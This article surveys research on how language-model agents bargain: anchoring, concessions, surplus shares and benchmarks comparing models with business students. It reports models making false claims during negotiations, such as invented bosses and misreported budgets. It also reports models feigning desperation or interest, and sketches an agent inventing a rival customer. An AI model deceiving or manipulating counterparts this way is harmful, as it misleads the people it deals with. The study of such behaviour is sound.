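# Whether language models capture or exploit the fine-grained dynamics of social negotiation

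## What happens in a negotiation and how models are tested on it

Negotiation is a dialogue in which parties with different interests look for an agreement that each of them prefers to no agreement. Examples include haggling over a used bicycle and settling a salary or the terms of a supply contract. The parties rarely state the worst terms they would accept. Each side tries to work out the other's limit from the offers it makes, the reasons it gives, and how it hesitates, hurries, jokes and complains.

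Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take part in such a dialogue. A model that acts over many steps toward a goal is called an agent. In a negotiation, an agent makes, accepts and refuses offers for whoever it represents, and the other party, human or model, is its counterpart. Companies increasingly use such agents in purchasing, contracting and sales, so it matters in practice how well the agents pick up the small signals exchanged in a negotiation and what they do with them. Researchers have long studied the same question in human bargainers.

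### One haggle, with numbers

Suppose a woman is selling a used bicycle and will take no less than $60 for it. The man who wants it will pay no more than $100. These limits are their reservation prices, and each knows only their own.

A party's reservation price usually depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Negotiation courses call this the BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". If a bicycle shop has offered the seller $60, she has no reason to take $55 from this buyer. If the shop then raises its offer to $70, her reservation price rises to $70 too. Similarly, the buyer has no reason to pay $110 here if he can find an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $100.

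The prices from $60 to $100 form the zone of possible agreement. Any price inside it leaves both people better off than walking away, and its width, $40, is the surplus they can divide. If the buyer's limit were $50, there would be no zone, and the sensible outcome would be no deal. At the start, neither person knows whether a zone exists.

They settle at $85. The seller gets $25 more than her limit, which is 62.5% of the $40 surplus, and the buyer keeps the other $15, or 37.5%. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) define the seller's share of the surplus as (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*) and the buyer's as (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*), where *s* is the seller's limit, *b* is the buyer's limit and *p* is the price. The two shares add up to one, so when the two sides negotiate only over price, any gain for one is a loss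 for the other.

Adding more terms changes that. Suppose delivering the bicycle is $5 worth of trouble for the seller and worth $20 to the buyer. With delivery included, the surplus grows from $40 to $55. At a price of $95, the seller gains $30 and the buyer $25, both more than before. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a set of negotiation tests taken from business-school courses. It calls the whole surplus the "pie" and separately scores how large a pie the parties make and how each party's share compares with the other's.

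The route to $85 might have looked like this:

| Round | Seller asks | Buyer bids |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $55 |
| 2 | $105 | $70 |
| 3 | $95 | $78 |
| 4 | $89 | $82 |
| 5 | $85 | accepts |

The seller's $120 is an anchor, an early number that pulls the final price toward itself. Every later move toward the other side is a concession. The seller makes concessions of $15, $10, $6 and $4. Bergemann and colleagues measure each concession as a fraction of the distance left to the party's own limit. By that measure, her first concession was 25% ($15 out of $60) and her last was about 14% ($4 out of $29).

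An anchor can work even if no one misjudges what the bicycle is worth. The midpoint of the zone is $80, but the midpoint of the two opening numbers is $87.50, because the seller opened further from her limit than the buyer did from his. If both sides then make equal concessions, the price ends up $7.50 above the middle of the zone, in her favor. If she had opened at $100, the midpoint of the openings would have been $77.50.

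### What the signals may give away

What people say around these numbers contains cues, which are features of wording, tone or timing that bear on a party's limits, urgency or attitude. When the seller asks $95, she might add, "I could probably go a little lower." This suggests that $95 is not her limit, and an attentive buyer would keep pushing. If the buyer mentions that he needs the bicycle by Friday, the seller can infer that a delay would be a problem for him and that he has little time to look elsewhere. She might hold her price, or offer to deliver on Thursday for a few dollars more, which would suit them both.

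A bargainer's successive offers can hint at their limit. Concessions that shrink from $15 to $4 suggest that the bargainer is getting close to it, but how much they reveal depends on what produces them. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scripted counterpart that, apart from some random noise, gives up a fraction of the remaining distance to its limit at each step. Without the noise, and if the fraction stays constant, two steps are enough to calculate the limit. For example, a seller might drop from $120 to $90 and then to $75. The second step, $15, is half the first, $30, so the seller gives up half the remaining distance each time. The first step was therefore half the distance from $120 to the limit, which puts the limit at $60.

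The same arithmetic gives the wrong answer for the woman with the bicycle. Her first two concessions, $15 and $10, imply a fraction of one third and a limit of $75, but her real limit is $60. She was shrinking her concessions to seem close to her limit, as experienced hagglers do, and a buyer who trusted the pattern would have stopped pushing too early. Bergemann and colleagues advise the models in their tests to shrink their concessions in order to signal a limit. Shrinking concessions can therefore be evidence of a negotiator's limit or a way to mislead the other side about it, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

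Negotiators can easily embellish what they say. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to haggle over goods from real Craigslist advertisements and encouraged them to embellish. One buyer wanted the item for their mother, who "is very sick". Another offered $20, told the seller to keep the helmet, and said the purchase was for a daughter who delivers lemonade. Sellers praised new lamps and spotless condition, and some offered free delivery. A bargainer would do badly to believe all of this or to ignore it all, because the stories may be invented but free delivery is a real concession.

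### What is known about people

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments on anchoring in which the party that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better outcome. First offers also strongly predicted the final price. The effect appeared both face to face and by e-mail, which matters for models because they bargain in text. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Making the first move* gives the usual explanation, which is that people's judgments shift toward any relevant number mentioned in the talks, most strongly when they are unsure of the value.

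In the same experiments, the advantage of making the first offer disappeared when the other negotiator thought about information that weighed against that offer. Negotiators could do this by focusing on their opponent's alternatives to a deal, their opponent's reservation price, or their own target. The first two involve considering the opponent's position. If models respond to first offers as people do, a model that estimates the seller's reservation price well and keeps it in mind should be hard to anchor.

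The best evidence on concessions and patience comes from *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020), which analysed bargaining on more than 25 million eBay listings whose sellers took offers. About a third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement, as theory predicts when both sides know each other's limits and so have nothing to learn by waiting. Most took longer or failed. As expected, parties with better outside options got better results. Other habits fit existing theory badly. People answered concessions with gradual concessions of their own, and they tended to make and accept offers halfway between the last two. Backus and colleagues take this as a sign that social norms, as well as calculation, govern how people bargain. In the bicycle negotiation, the last two offers were $89 and $82, and the final price was within a dollar of their midpoint.

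According to Bergemann and colleagues' summary of the eBay study, more patient buyers also paid lower prices, and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. These findings come from records of ordinary trade, so patient buyers may have paid less partly for another reason, such as needing the item less.

### Capturing, exploiting, manipulating

A model in a negotiation could do three different things with a remark like "I need it by Friday", and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

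A model could capture the cue, meaning represent it correctly. It can then report, when asked, that the buyer is short of time, or predict that he will settle sooner than he otherwise would.

A model could exploit the cue by using it to gain at the buyer's expense. For example, a selling agent that would have dropped its price to $85 stays at $89 because it has noticed the deadline. The buyer may dislike this, but the agent hasn't lied to him, and he can still compare the price with his other options.

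The agent could instead manipulate him by falsely saying that another customer is coming on Thursday evening, because he seems to give way under time pressure. Manipulation here means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment, whereas honest bargaining gives them reasons or better terms. People disagree about exactly where to draw the line between the two.

None of the three guarantees the others. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap between knowing what the other side wants and using that knowledge. It argues that people who understand a counterpart can often be trusted to use that understanding, but that the same can't be assumed of a model. A bargainer can also gain without reading the other side. Zhang and colleagues included a script that gives up 30% of its remaining room with every offer and ignores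 all messages. Where a deal was possible, it still took about 39% of the surplus on average. A good price alone therefore does not show that a model understood a cue. Similarly, the invented Thursday customer might work on a buyer the agent knows nothing about.

Capture, exploitation and manipulation each require different evidence. To check what a model has captured, Zhang and colleagues have it state in every round what it believes about the counterpart's limit, urgency and general stance, and they compare its answers with the truth. Cosentino and colleagues go through the reasoning a model writes before each offer and extract its beliefs about what the counterpart wants. To test for exploitation, researchers have to check whether the model uses its beliefs to make offers that get it a better deal. To test for manipulation, they have to compare what the model told the counterpart with what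 it knew to be true, and find some sign that the counterpart's decision changed as a result.

### How a test is built

A typical test starts by giving each side a private price limit, called a reservation price. Bergemann and colleagues took 2,332 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings and drew each side's reservation price at random, within ranges based on past prices. A deal was possible in about 65% of the resulting cases, and in the rest a competent agent should have walked away. Each model receives its limit in its written instructions, along with the item's description and some advice on tactics. Closing a deal beyond that limit counts as a failure.

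In this design, the seller posts a price, the buyer answers, and the two alternate for at most ten rounds. A model can write private reasoning that the counterpart never sees, send a message in ordinary language, or make a binding offer through a separate command. Offers have a separate command because a message such as "bikes like this go for 80" could be an offer, a suggestion or a remark about the market, and nobody can score the exchange without knowing which. With binding offers kept separate, a program can calculate the surplus share, the pace of concessions and the deal rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in agreement.

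The results of a negotiation test depend heavily on the opponent, and the cheapest opponent is another model. Bergemann and colleagues had five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, play buyer and seller against one another and against copies of themselves over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in all. Such tournaments show which agent beats which but are less good at showing why, since a high score may reflect a strong player or a weak counterpart.

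Zhang and colleagues replaced the second model with the scripted bargainer described above. In each episode the bargainer has a hidden limit, a hidden degree of urgency and one of three stances: conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Formulas decide whether it accepts, walks away or makes a new offer, and urgency makes it concede faster. A language model then puts the move into words without changing the price, following a cue to sound ready to concede, to hold firm or to apply pressure. In some versions the bargainer's wording reflects its true stance, and in others it reveals little, so comparing them shows how much the cues helped the model under test. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 episodes. Because the evaluators know every rule, they can also calculate how well an ideal player would have done.

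The formulas that provide this control respond only to the numbers offered, the time and the counterpart's own hidden traits, so a persuasive story doesn't affect how the counterpart behaves. A script of this kind can show whether a model captures a cue and profits from it, but not whether the model could talk a person into a bad deal.

Zhu and colleagues collected 167 negotiation sessions from business students at the end of a negotiation course. In 23 sessions, two students bargained with each other over a job offer. In 89, a student sold a property to a model, and in 55, a student and a model negotiated the terms of a job. The students chatted through a web page for up to six rounds, with course credit, personal feedback and a cash lottery as incentives. Because the researchers assigned each side's negotiating limits, they could score students and models on the same scale. Sessions with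 people are slow to collect, and the same project gathered more than 25,000 transcripts of models bargaining with each other.

Such tests are older than today's models. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which crowd workers divided books, hats and balls without knowing what the items were worth to each other. Small neural networks trained to imitate these people wrote fluently but compromised too readily. When the researchers instead trained the networks to score points and had them choose messages with that aim, some feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could "give it up" later. He and colleagues (2018) released 6,682 negotiations over 1,402 Craigslist postings, in which the buyer had a private target price. Their own system used one part to choose each move and another to word it. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia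 and colleagues, 2024) had general-purpose language models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2 split money, swap resources and trade goods. GPT-4's final prices followed the opening price closely, with a rank correlation of 0.716, but the seller's costs varied between games and may have raised both prices. Like the eBay traders, GPT-4 tended to split the difference. When instructed to fake desperation, it improved its payoff by 20% against a copy of itself without that instruction.

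Researchers still disagree about what these agents can do, even with newer models and tests. Some believe the best models now bargain as well as trained people, or better, based largely on Zhu and colleagues' student sessions. Cosentino and colleagues hold that models read the other side correctly but fail to use what they learn. The 2024 results on faked desperation had already suggested a third view, that models can be used to manipulate the other side whether or not they otherwise bargain well.

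## The view that models now bargain as well as trained people

People who hold this view judge a negotiator by results. They argue that a leading model with a clear goal, a private limit and a live opponent does at least as well as someone who has just finished a negotiation course. They add that the winning models open high, concede in measured steps and wait, as bargaining theory recommends, so their results appear to reflect skill. Zhu and colleagues put the claim cautiously, writing that a representative leading model "matches or exceeds this human baseline in our evaluation settings".

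They also explain why this result should count for more than a high exam mark. Exam questions can leak into a model's training data, and once most models answer nearly all of them correctly, the exam can no longer show which models are better. A negotiation has no answer key because the outcome depends on what the opponent does, and the test gets harder as opponents improve.

### From 326 models to 13

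Zhu and colleagues started with 326 chat models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They dropped those that failed to respond reliably, which left 232. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself over the sale of a landmark house. The buyer wanted to redevelop the site commercially, and the seller would not sell at any price to someone who might do that, so the only sensible outcome was no deal.

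The 149 models that walked away in all six attempts went on to *SnyderMed*, a negotiation over a short consulting job with six terms, including the start date, office, salary and signing bonus. To pass, both copies of a model had to record identical terms, respect the caps on certain payments and beat their outside options, again in all six attempts. Only 20 models passed. The researchers then removed unstable, slow and near-duplicate models, added some newly released ones, and ended up with 13.

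The claim therefore applies only to a few top models. Most models that could recognize when no deal was possible could not reliably complete feasible deals.

### How large a pie people and models make

In *SnyderMed*, the candidate values money in a signing bonus more than the same money in salary, and the recruiter gains a lot if the candidate joins a particular division. Good bargainers can find these differences and trade on them. The 23 pairs of students reached an average of 87.4% of the largest possible pie. GPT-5 playing a copy of itself reached 96.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 95.3% and Grok 4 94.3%, all significantly more than the students. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.4%.

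The researchers also ran each model with scaffolding, added software that makes the model prepare before every message. The model first writes a private record of each side's offers, the counterpart's best offer so far, and the counterpart's apparent priorities and limits. It marks each priority or limit as either stated by the counterpart or guessed. It then uses the record to set a goal and plan for the round.

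In one excerpt from these games, the candidate's model both captured a cue and used it. The recruiter had offered a $40,000 signing bonus and then lowered it to $25,000. The model recorded the reduction, noted that the recruiter's real ceiling was unclear, and planned to request $40,000 with $35,000 as a floor. In its next message, it requested the earlier bonus and offered to sign that day.

Another excerpt went less well. The recruiter's model correctly noted that the candidate had given up vacation time in the hope of a higher salary. It then offered $148,000, but in the same message it gave $150,000 as its ceiling and asked which number the candidate could accept. This gave the candidate little reason to accept $148,000.

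With scaffolding, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80.0% to 90.3% of the possible pie, and Grok 3 rose from 85.4% to 96.2%, which put it above the students. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 hardly changed. However, these averages cover only the games that ended in a verified agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 75.4% to 86.0% but completed only 12 of its 20 games with scaffolding, compared with all 20 without it. If the failures count as zero, its average falls from 75% without scaffolding to about 52% with it.

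### GPT-5 against students

Zhu and colleagues had students negotiate directly against GPT-5. In *Main Street*, a student sold a small building to the model. Price was the only term, and the two sides had $200,000 of surplus to divide. Of the 89 sessions, 82 ended in a deal. The main analysis uses 68 of these, chosen so that the student spoke first in half of them and the model had scaffolding in half. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. It took 58.1% without scaffolding and 62.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

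In *Hire Talent*, a job negotiation with seven terms, the students took 53.8% and GPT-5, with scaffolding, took 46.2%. The students had received coaching on such negotiations just beforehand. The difference was not statistically significant, but the analysis included only 40 deals, and the 95% confidence interval for the students' share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%. That range includes both a comfortable win and a modest loss for the students, so the result does not show that the two sides were evenly matched.

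The *Main Street* result is clearer, but the student was always the seller and the model always the buyer, and no two students played each other. If buyers have the easier role, some of GPT-5's margin comes from the role. Roles may well matter in these exercises. In *Hire Talent*, students playing the recruiter averaged 33,675 points and those playing the candidate averaged 23,100, although that difference was also not statistically significant. A few dozen *Main Street* sessions between students would show how much of the 60% is due to the model rather than its role.

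The trained people in *Main Street* were students. Of the 64 who described their negotiating experience, one had negotiated professionally and 41 had negotiated only a few times. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students performed about as well as professionals, but their own data compare GPT-5 only with people who have taken one course.

### What the ranking leaves out

To rank the models, the researchers had each of the 13 play every other in both roles, six times per pairing, which makes 936 games for each scenario. A model's raw average would partly reflect which role it played and who spoke first. They therefore estimated a skill score for each model from all the games at once. The expected share of the pie for model A against model B is

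logistic(*a* − *b* + *f* + *r*), where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' skills, *f* is the effect of speaking first (positive if A does, negative if B does), and *r* is the advantage of A's role in that scenario. If these effects cancel out, A's expected share is 50%. If A is 0.4 more skilled and nothing else favors either model, A's expected share is about 60%.

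GPT-5 had the highest average share overall, at 58.2%, when no model had scaffolding. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average share in scenarios with several terms, at 58.9%, but only 44.7% when price was the only term. The overall ranking can therefore mislead someone choosing an agent, since the best model for haggling over a repair bill would differ from the best one for negotiating an executive's contract.

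The models also reached similar results with different amounts of lying. A judging model read each transcript alongside both sides' private instructions and flagged false factual claims, such as an invented boss or a misreported budget. Grok 4 made about 11 such claims per 100 messages, GPT-5 about 23 and Gemini 3 Pro about 40. Lying was often more common when price was the only term. OpenAI's o4-mini-high rose from about 6 lies per 100 messages to about 47, perhaps because a bargainer who can argue only about price resorts to claims that nobody can check.

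Across 3,270 deals with several terms, lying one standard deviation more was associated with a share about 1.9 percentage points larger. A better reputation, meaning the judging model's view of whether one would want to deal with the party again, was associated with a share about 1.8 points smaller. Both associations are small and come from games in which nobody had to meet the same counterpart again.

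Zhu and colleagues checked whether each model could correctly state what its final deal was worth to itself. GPT-5.2 was always correct. GPT-4.1 was correct 5.4% of the time, yet it took an average of 46% of the surplus in the same scenarios. When the researchers controlled for which models were negotiating, accuracy did not predict a larger share. A respectable share is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the other side's payoff, since a model can win that share while misstating its own.

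Claude Opus 4.5 recorded its final terms in the required format only 68.3% of the time, often because it added commentary. This is a failure to follow instructions, not a weakness in bargaining, but it would matter to a company whose software has to read those terms.

### Why a high opening and measured concessions win

Bergemann and colleagues' tournament is relevant to the claim that winning models bargain as theory recommends, although it had no human players. The table covers the 400 products, out of 600, on which a deal was possible. Each figure is an average over all five opponents.

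| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86% | 95% |

Sellers did better partly because they posted the first price. In each role, o3 had both the largest share and the highest deal rate. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up on average 55% of the remaining distance to its limit each round.

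Bergemann and colleagues explain this as price discrimination, charging buyers different prices according to what each will pay. Suppose a seller who will accept $60 opens at $180. Each time a buyer refuses, she cuts her price by half the remaining distance to $60, so it falls to $120, then $90, then $75. If one buyer would pay up to $130 and another up to $100, and each accepts the first price below their limit, the first pays $120 and the second pays $90.

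1. At $180, both buyers refuse.
2. At $120, the buyer with the $130 limit accepts, and the seller gains $60.
3. The other buyer refuses $120 and accepts $90, and the seller gains $30.

She makes $90 in all. With a fixed price of $120 she would have lost the second buyer, and with a fixed price of $90 she would have given the first buyer a $30 discount. Either way she would have made $60. Opening high lets her try several prices, and conceding saves the sale to the buyer who cannot pay the higher ones.

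The first buyer could refuse $120 and wait for $90, so the method works only on buyers who are in a hurry, are afraid of losing the item, or don't expect the price to keep falling.

In the tournament, o3 as seller took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% from a copy of itself. Both buyers faced the same set of products, so the gap reflects how firmly each held out, which Bergemann and colleagues call "strategic resistance", rather than what each could afford. One thing o3 did as a seller was charge the less stubborn buyer more.

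Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest. As a buyer, it gave up 67% of the remaining distance to its limit each round, compared with 47% for o3. Suppose both have a limit of $100 and open at $55. After two concessions at these rates, Flash is bidding about $95 and o3 about $87. Flash gets close to its limit before the seller has needed to test it, which is why its share is so low.

Flash's low deal rate is more surprising, since a buyer who concedes quickly should close more deals. A likely reason is that such a buyer soon has little left to concede. If Flash has a limit of $100 and has already offered $95, it can add only $5. If the seller is still asking $110 but would accept as little as $60, Flash has almost nothing left to offer in return for a lower price and may leave, even though any price between $60 and $100 would be acceptable to both. The results by price fit this explanation. Flash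 closed only 80% of possible deals in the second-lowest fifth of buyer limits, where the range of prices acceptable to both sides tends to be narrow, and 90% in the highest fifth, where it is wide. It also kept 17% of the surplus in the lowest fifth and 30% in the highest, while o3 kept between 44% and 50% in every fifth.

Conceding slowly does not always work, however. Among sellers, o3 conceded fastest and did best, after starting from much further away, while Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowest and had the lowest deal rate. The tournament included only five models, which differ in many ways besides pace, so it shows that certain habits are associated with success but not that any of them causes it. Different habits may succeed elsewhere. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents in a tournament at MIT reached an impasse more often.

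Hard bargaining by o3 also pushed weaker models into losses. In the 200 cases where no deal made sense, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit 11.5% of the time when o3 was the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. As the buyer, o3 paid more than its own limit at most 0.5% of the time against any opponent.

There are two reasons to doubt that textbook play shows the models understood their counterparts. First, their instructions included the textbook advice on tactics. All five models had the same advice, so the tournament does show which of them followed it best. Second, the method doesn't require reading the buyer. The seller in the example knew nothing about either buyer until that buyer accepted, and an automatic price cut every minute would have sorted them just as well. To show that o3 captured cues, researchers would need evidence that it conceded differently depending on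 what a particular buyer wrote or offered, which an average concession rate can't provide.

### Equal totals from different play

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how people and models bargain. In the study, 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips in each of two, three or four colors. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other color, each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 per chip. Players take turns proposing a total of nine trades, and the other two accept or refuse each one. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. Each person played two games and received their gains from one of them in cash.

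The researchers then had groups of GPT-4o and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, play from the same starting positions. They also wrote a Bayesian agent for the game. This program lists the values its opponents might have and assigns a probability to each. When an opponent accepts or refuses a trade, the program removes the values that would have made that choice unprofitable. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is its own profit multiplied by the chance that someone accepts.

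In the three-color version, groups of GPT-4o agents earned 62% of the largest possible total, and groups of people earned 59%. Across all three versions, the Bayesian agents earned 74% to 80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro earned 42% to 45%. Judging by the totals alone, GPT-4o seems able to substitute for a person.

They traded quite differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and many said they aimed to be fair or cooperative. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other copies of the model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and often had their offers refused.

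Qian and colleagues also checked whether an early trade kept players from making a better one later. In one game, a player traded nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten for ten, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. GPT-4o agents often used up their chips early in this way.

These differences don't show up in a group's total because the total doesn't depend on who profits from a trade. Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents, another values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If the first player gives three blue chips for three green ones, she gains 90 cents and the other player gains $1.20. If she gives three blue chips for one green one, she loses 10 cents and the other player gains $2.20. The group gains $2.10 either way. When every player is a copy of the same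 generous model, each also tends to get back from the others what it gives away.

Qian and colleagues never mixed people, models and Bayesian agents in one group, so the scores do not measure how well GPT-4o would do against someone who asks for more than they give. They warn that such a counterpart could exploit GPT-4o's readiness to concede. The players also could not talk to each other, so the game tests how well they learn from offers and refusals, and leaves out hedging, warmth and every other signal carried by words.

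### What an equal score allows one to infer

A model that scores at least as well as people can do the job under the conditions of the test, and that may be enough for a company deciding whether to let an agent buy its office chairs. But the score doesn't by itself show that the model captured the same dynamics as a person, because a model has advantages unrelated to reading people.

For example, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against professional canvassers, champion debaters and other persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even than experts who had prepared and stood to win £1,000. Several lines of evidence indicated that the advantage came from how quickly the systems could bring large amounts of information into a conversation. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI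 that had to write at human speed and length. Persuading someone about an issue differs from agreeing on a price, but GPT-5's advantage over the students could have a similarly mundane source, and nobody has yet run *Main Street* with the model slowed down.

Models that bargain as well as students could still do much better. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained specifically to bargain as a buyer earned an average reward of 0.408 against GPT-5.4 as the seller. When GPT-5.4, a leading general-purpose model, played the buyer against the same seller, it earned 0.182, less than half as much.

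More capable models also do not always take a larger share of the surplus. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply contracts and doubled the retail price of the goods to increase the surplus available. The buyer's share then rose most with the smaller models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and stayed comparatively stable with the flagship model. A firm that uses the most capable model as its buyer may therefore get a more even split than it wanted.

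The scaffolding in *PieArena* comes closest to a test of whether reading the counterpart matters. It made GPT-5 write down what the student seemed to want and plan around it, but any change in the model's share in *Main Street* was small enough to be due to chance. The final prices are consistent with two explanations. GPT-5 may already have been keeping track of what the student wanted without the extra step, or doing so may add little when price is the only term and the result depends mostly on a firm opening and measured concessions.

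## The view that models read the other side but do not use what they read

People who hold this view think that current models are good at knowing what a counterpart wants but much weaker at using that knowledge to get a better deal. Scaffolding made little measurable difference to GPT-5's prices in *Main Street*, as one would expect if these are separate abilities.

Suppose a car dealer learns that a customer badly wants a luxury interior. To profit from this, the dealer has to hold the interior back, ask for something in return, and stick to that demand for several rounds while the customer pushes on other terms. A dealer who offers the interior immediately has understood the customer just as well but gets nothing for it. Chatbots learn in training to find out what people want and provide it, so a model might well make the same immediate offer. Better knowledge of the counterpart could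 then make the deal worse for the side the model represents.

### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino and colleagues tested this by giving models knowledge of the other side and observing what they did with it. In their experiment, a buyer and a seller negotiate a car's price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. The buyer can pay between $20,000 and $45,000, and the seller can accept between $25,000 and $55,000. A program randomly sets how much each side cares about each term. The buyer always wants a lower price and the seller a higher one, but they may want the same color.

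Each side's utility, its score for a contract, is a weighted sum of the terms, rescaled so that 0 is the worst contract that side could sign and 1 is its ideal. Walking away also scores 0, so whenever a negotiation failed, some contract would have left both sides better off.

Copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both buyer and seller. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving a list of the counterpart's preferences to neither side, only the buyer, only the seller or both. Each list sorted the preferences into critical, important and flexible. The researchers then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

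The list came with advice to treat the counterpart's critical items as leverage, never give them away for free, and offer the counterpart just enough to accept. A model that failed to exploit the list did so despite being told to use it.

### What the list was worth

| Who had a list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Joint welfare | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
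| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Joint welfare, the sum of the two utilities, rose slightly as the models learned more about each other. But when only the seller had a list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is too large to attribute to chance. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but a gain for the seller is very unlikely. DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly, with the buyer gaining 0.070 and the seller losing 0.016. Having a list made little difference to the buyer with either model.

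These averages cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the informed seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyer's barely moves, from 0.57 to 0.56. With either way of counting, the seller gained nothing from knowing what the buyer wanted. The failure rates are noisy, though. When Cosentino and colleagues reran the condition without lists for a later test, 5% of negotiations failed instead of 13%.

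Much of the sellers' loss came from terms other than price. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior did not get a higher price in return. Their final prices were within about $1,000 of those in deals where the buyer had conceded.

A rule of the experiment may explain part of this. A model answering an offer needed to list only the terms it wanted to change, and the software filled in the rest from the counterpart's offer. A seller that replied only about the price therefore accepted the interior and warranty the buyer had proposed. The rule makes it easier to give something away without deciding to, though a human seller with a paper contract might make the same mistake.

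In 123 deals for sedans, the first price that either side named also predicted the final price well, while the weights that the two sides put on price predicted it poorly. This is a sign of bad bargaining. When both sides' utilities are weighted sums, an efficient contract sets almost every term at one end of the range that both sides allow, depending on who has more at stake. The price should therefore usually be close to $25,000 or $45,000, with other terms making up for it. A price that stays near the opening number suggests that the models adjusted it step by step and did not look for such trades. However, the opening prices were not randomly assigned, so the correlation does not show how much the opening number itself affected the deal.

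### Whether the models had read the counterpart

If the models had ignored the list, these results would be weak evidence about the gap between knowing and acting. Cosentino and colleagues therefore had another language model pick out the claims about the counterpart in each model's written reasoning. They counted a claim as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price.

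By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' claims were correct. Informed sellers reached that level more slowly. Before making any offer, one informed buyer correctly wrote that the seller wanted a high price, preferred sedans and liked annual service. It added that the seller cared little about the trade-in value or the down payment, "so those are areas I can push on."

However, that buyer had a list of the answers in its instructions. Its accuracy shows that it took in the list and could plan around it, but repeating a list is easier than working out someone's priorities from what they say. The models without a list also did better than chance, which is better evidence that models can read the other side. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence about what models fail to do with knowledge than about how well they acquire it.

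### Scoring a single turn

To find out where the knowledge went to waste, Cosentino and colleagues scored each new offer in two ways. Their first measure, *c*, is the concession toward the counterpart:

*c* = the sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the terms that the model mentions when reasoning about the counterpart.

Here *d* is +1 if the model believes that the counterpart wants more of something and −1 if it believes that the counterpart wants less. Δ is the change from the model's previous offer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other measure, *g*, is the model's own gain:

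*g* is the average of *s* × Δ over the model's own top priorities, where *s* is +1 if more is better for the model and −1 if less is better.

For example, a seller's top two priorities might be a high price and a high down payment. The seller believes the buyer wants a lower price, and it cuts its asking price by $3,000, or 10% of its $30,000 range, without asking for anything in return.

- *c* = (−1) × (−0.10) = 0.10
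- *g* = (−0.10 + 0) / 2 = −0.05

Suppose the seller makes the same cut but also raises the down payment by five percentage points, which is 0.20 of its range. The concession is still 0.10, because *c* counts only moves that help the buyer, and a higher down payment does not. The seller's own gain becomes (−0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = +0.05. Cosentino and colleagues call this kind of turn strategic, since the seller gives the buyer something and gets more of what it wants.

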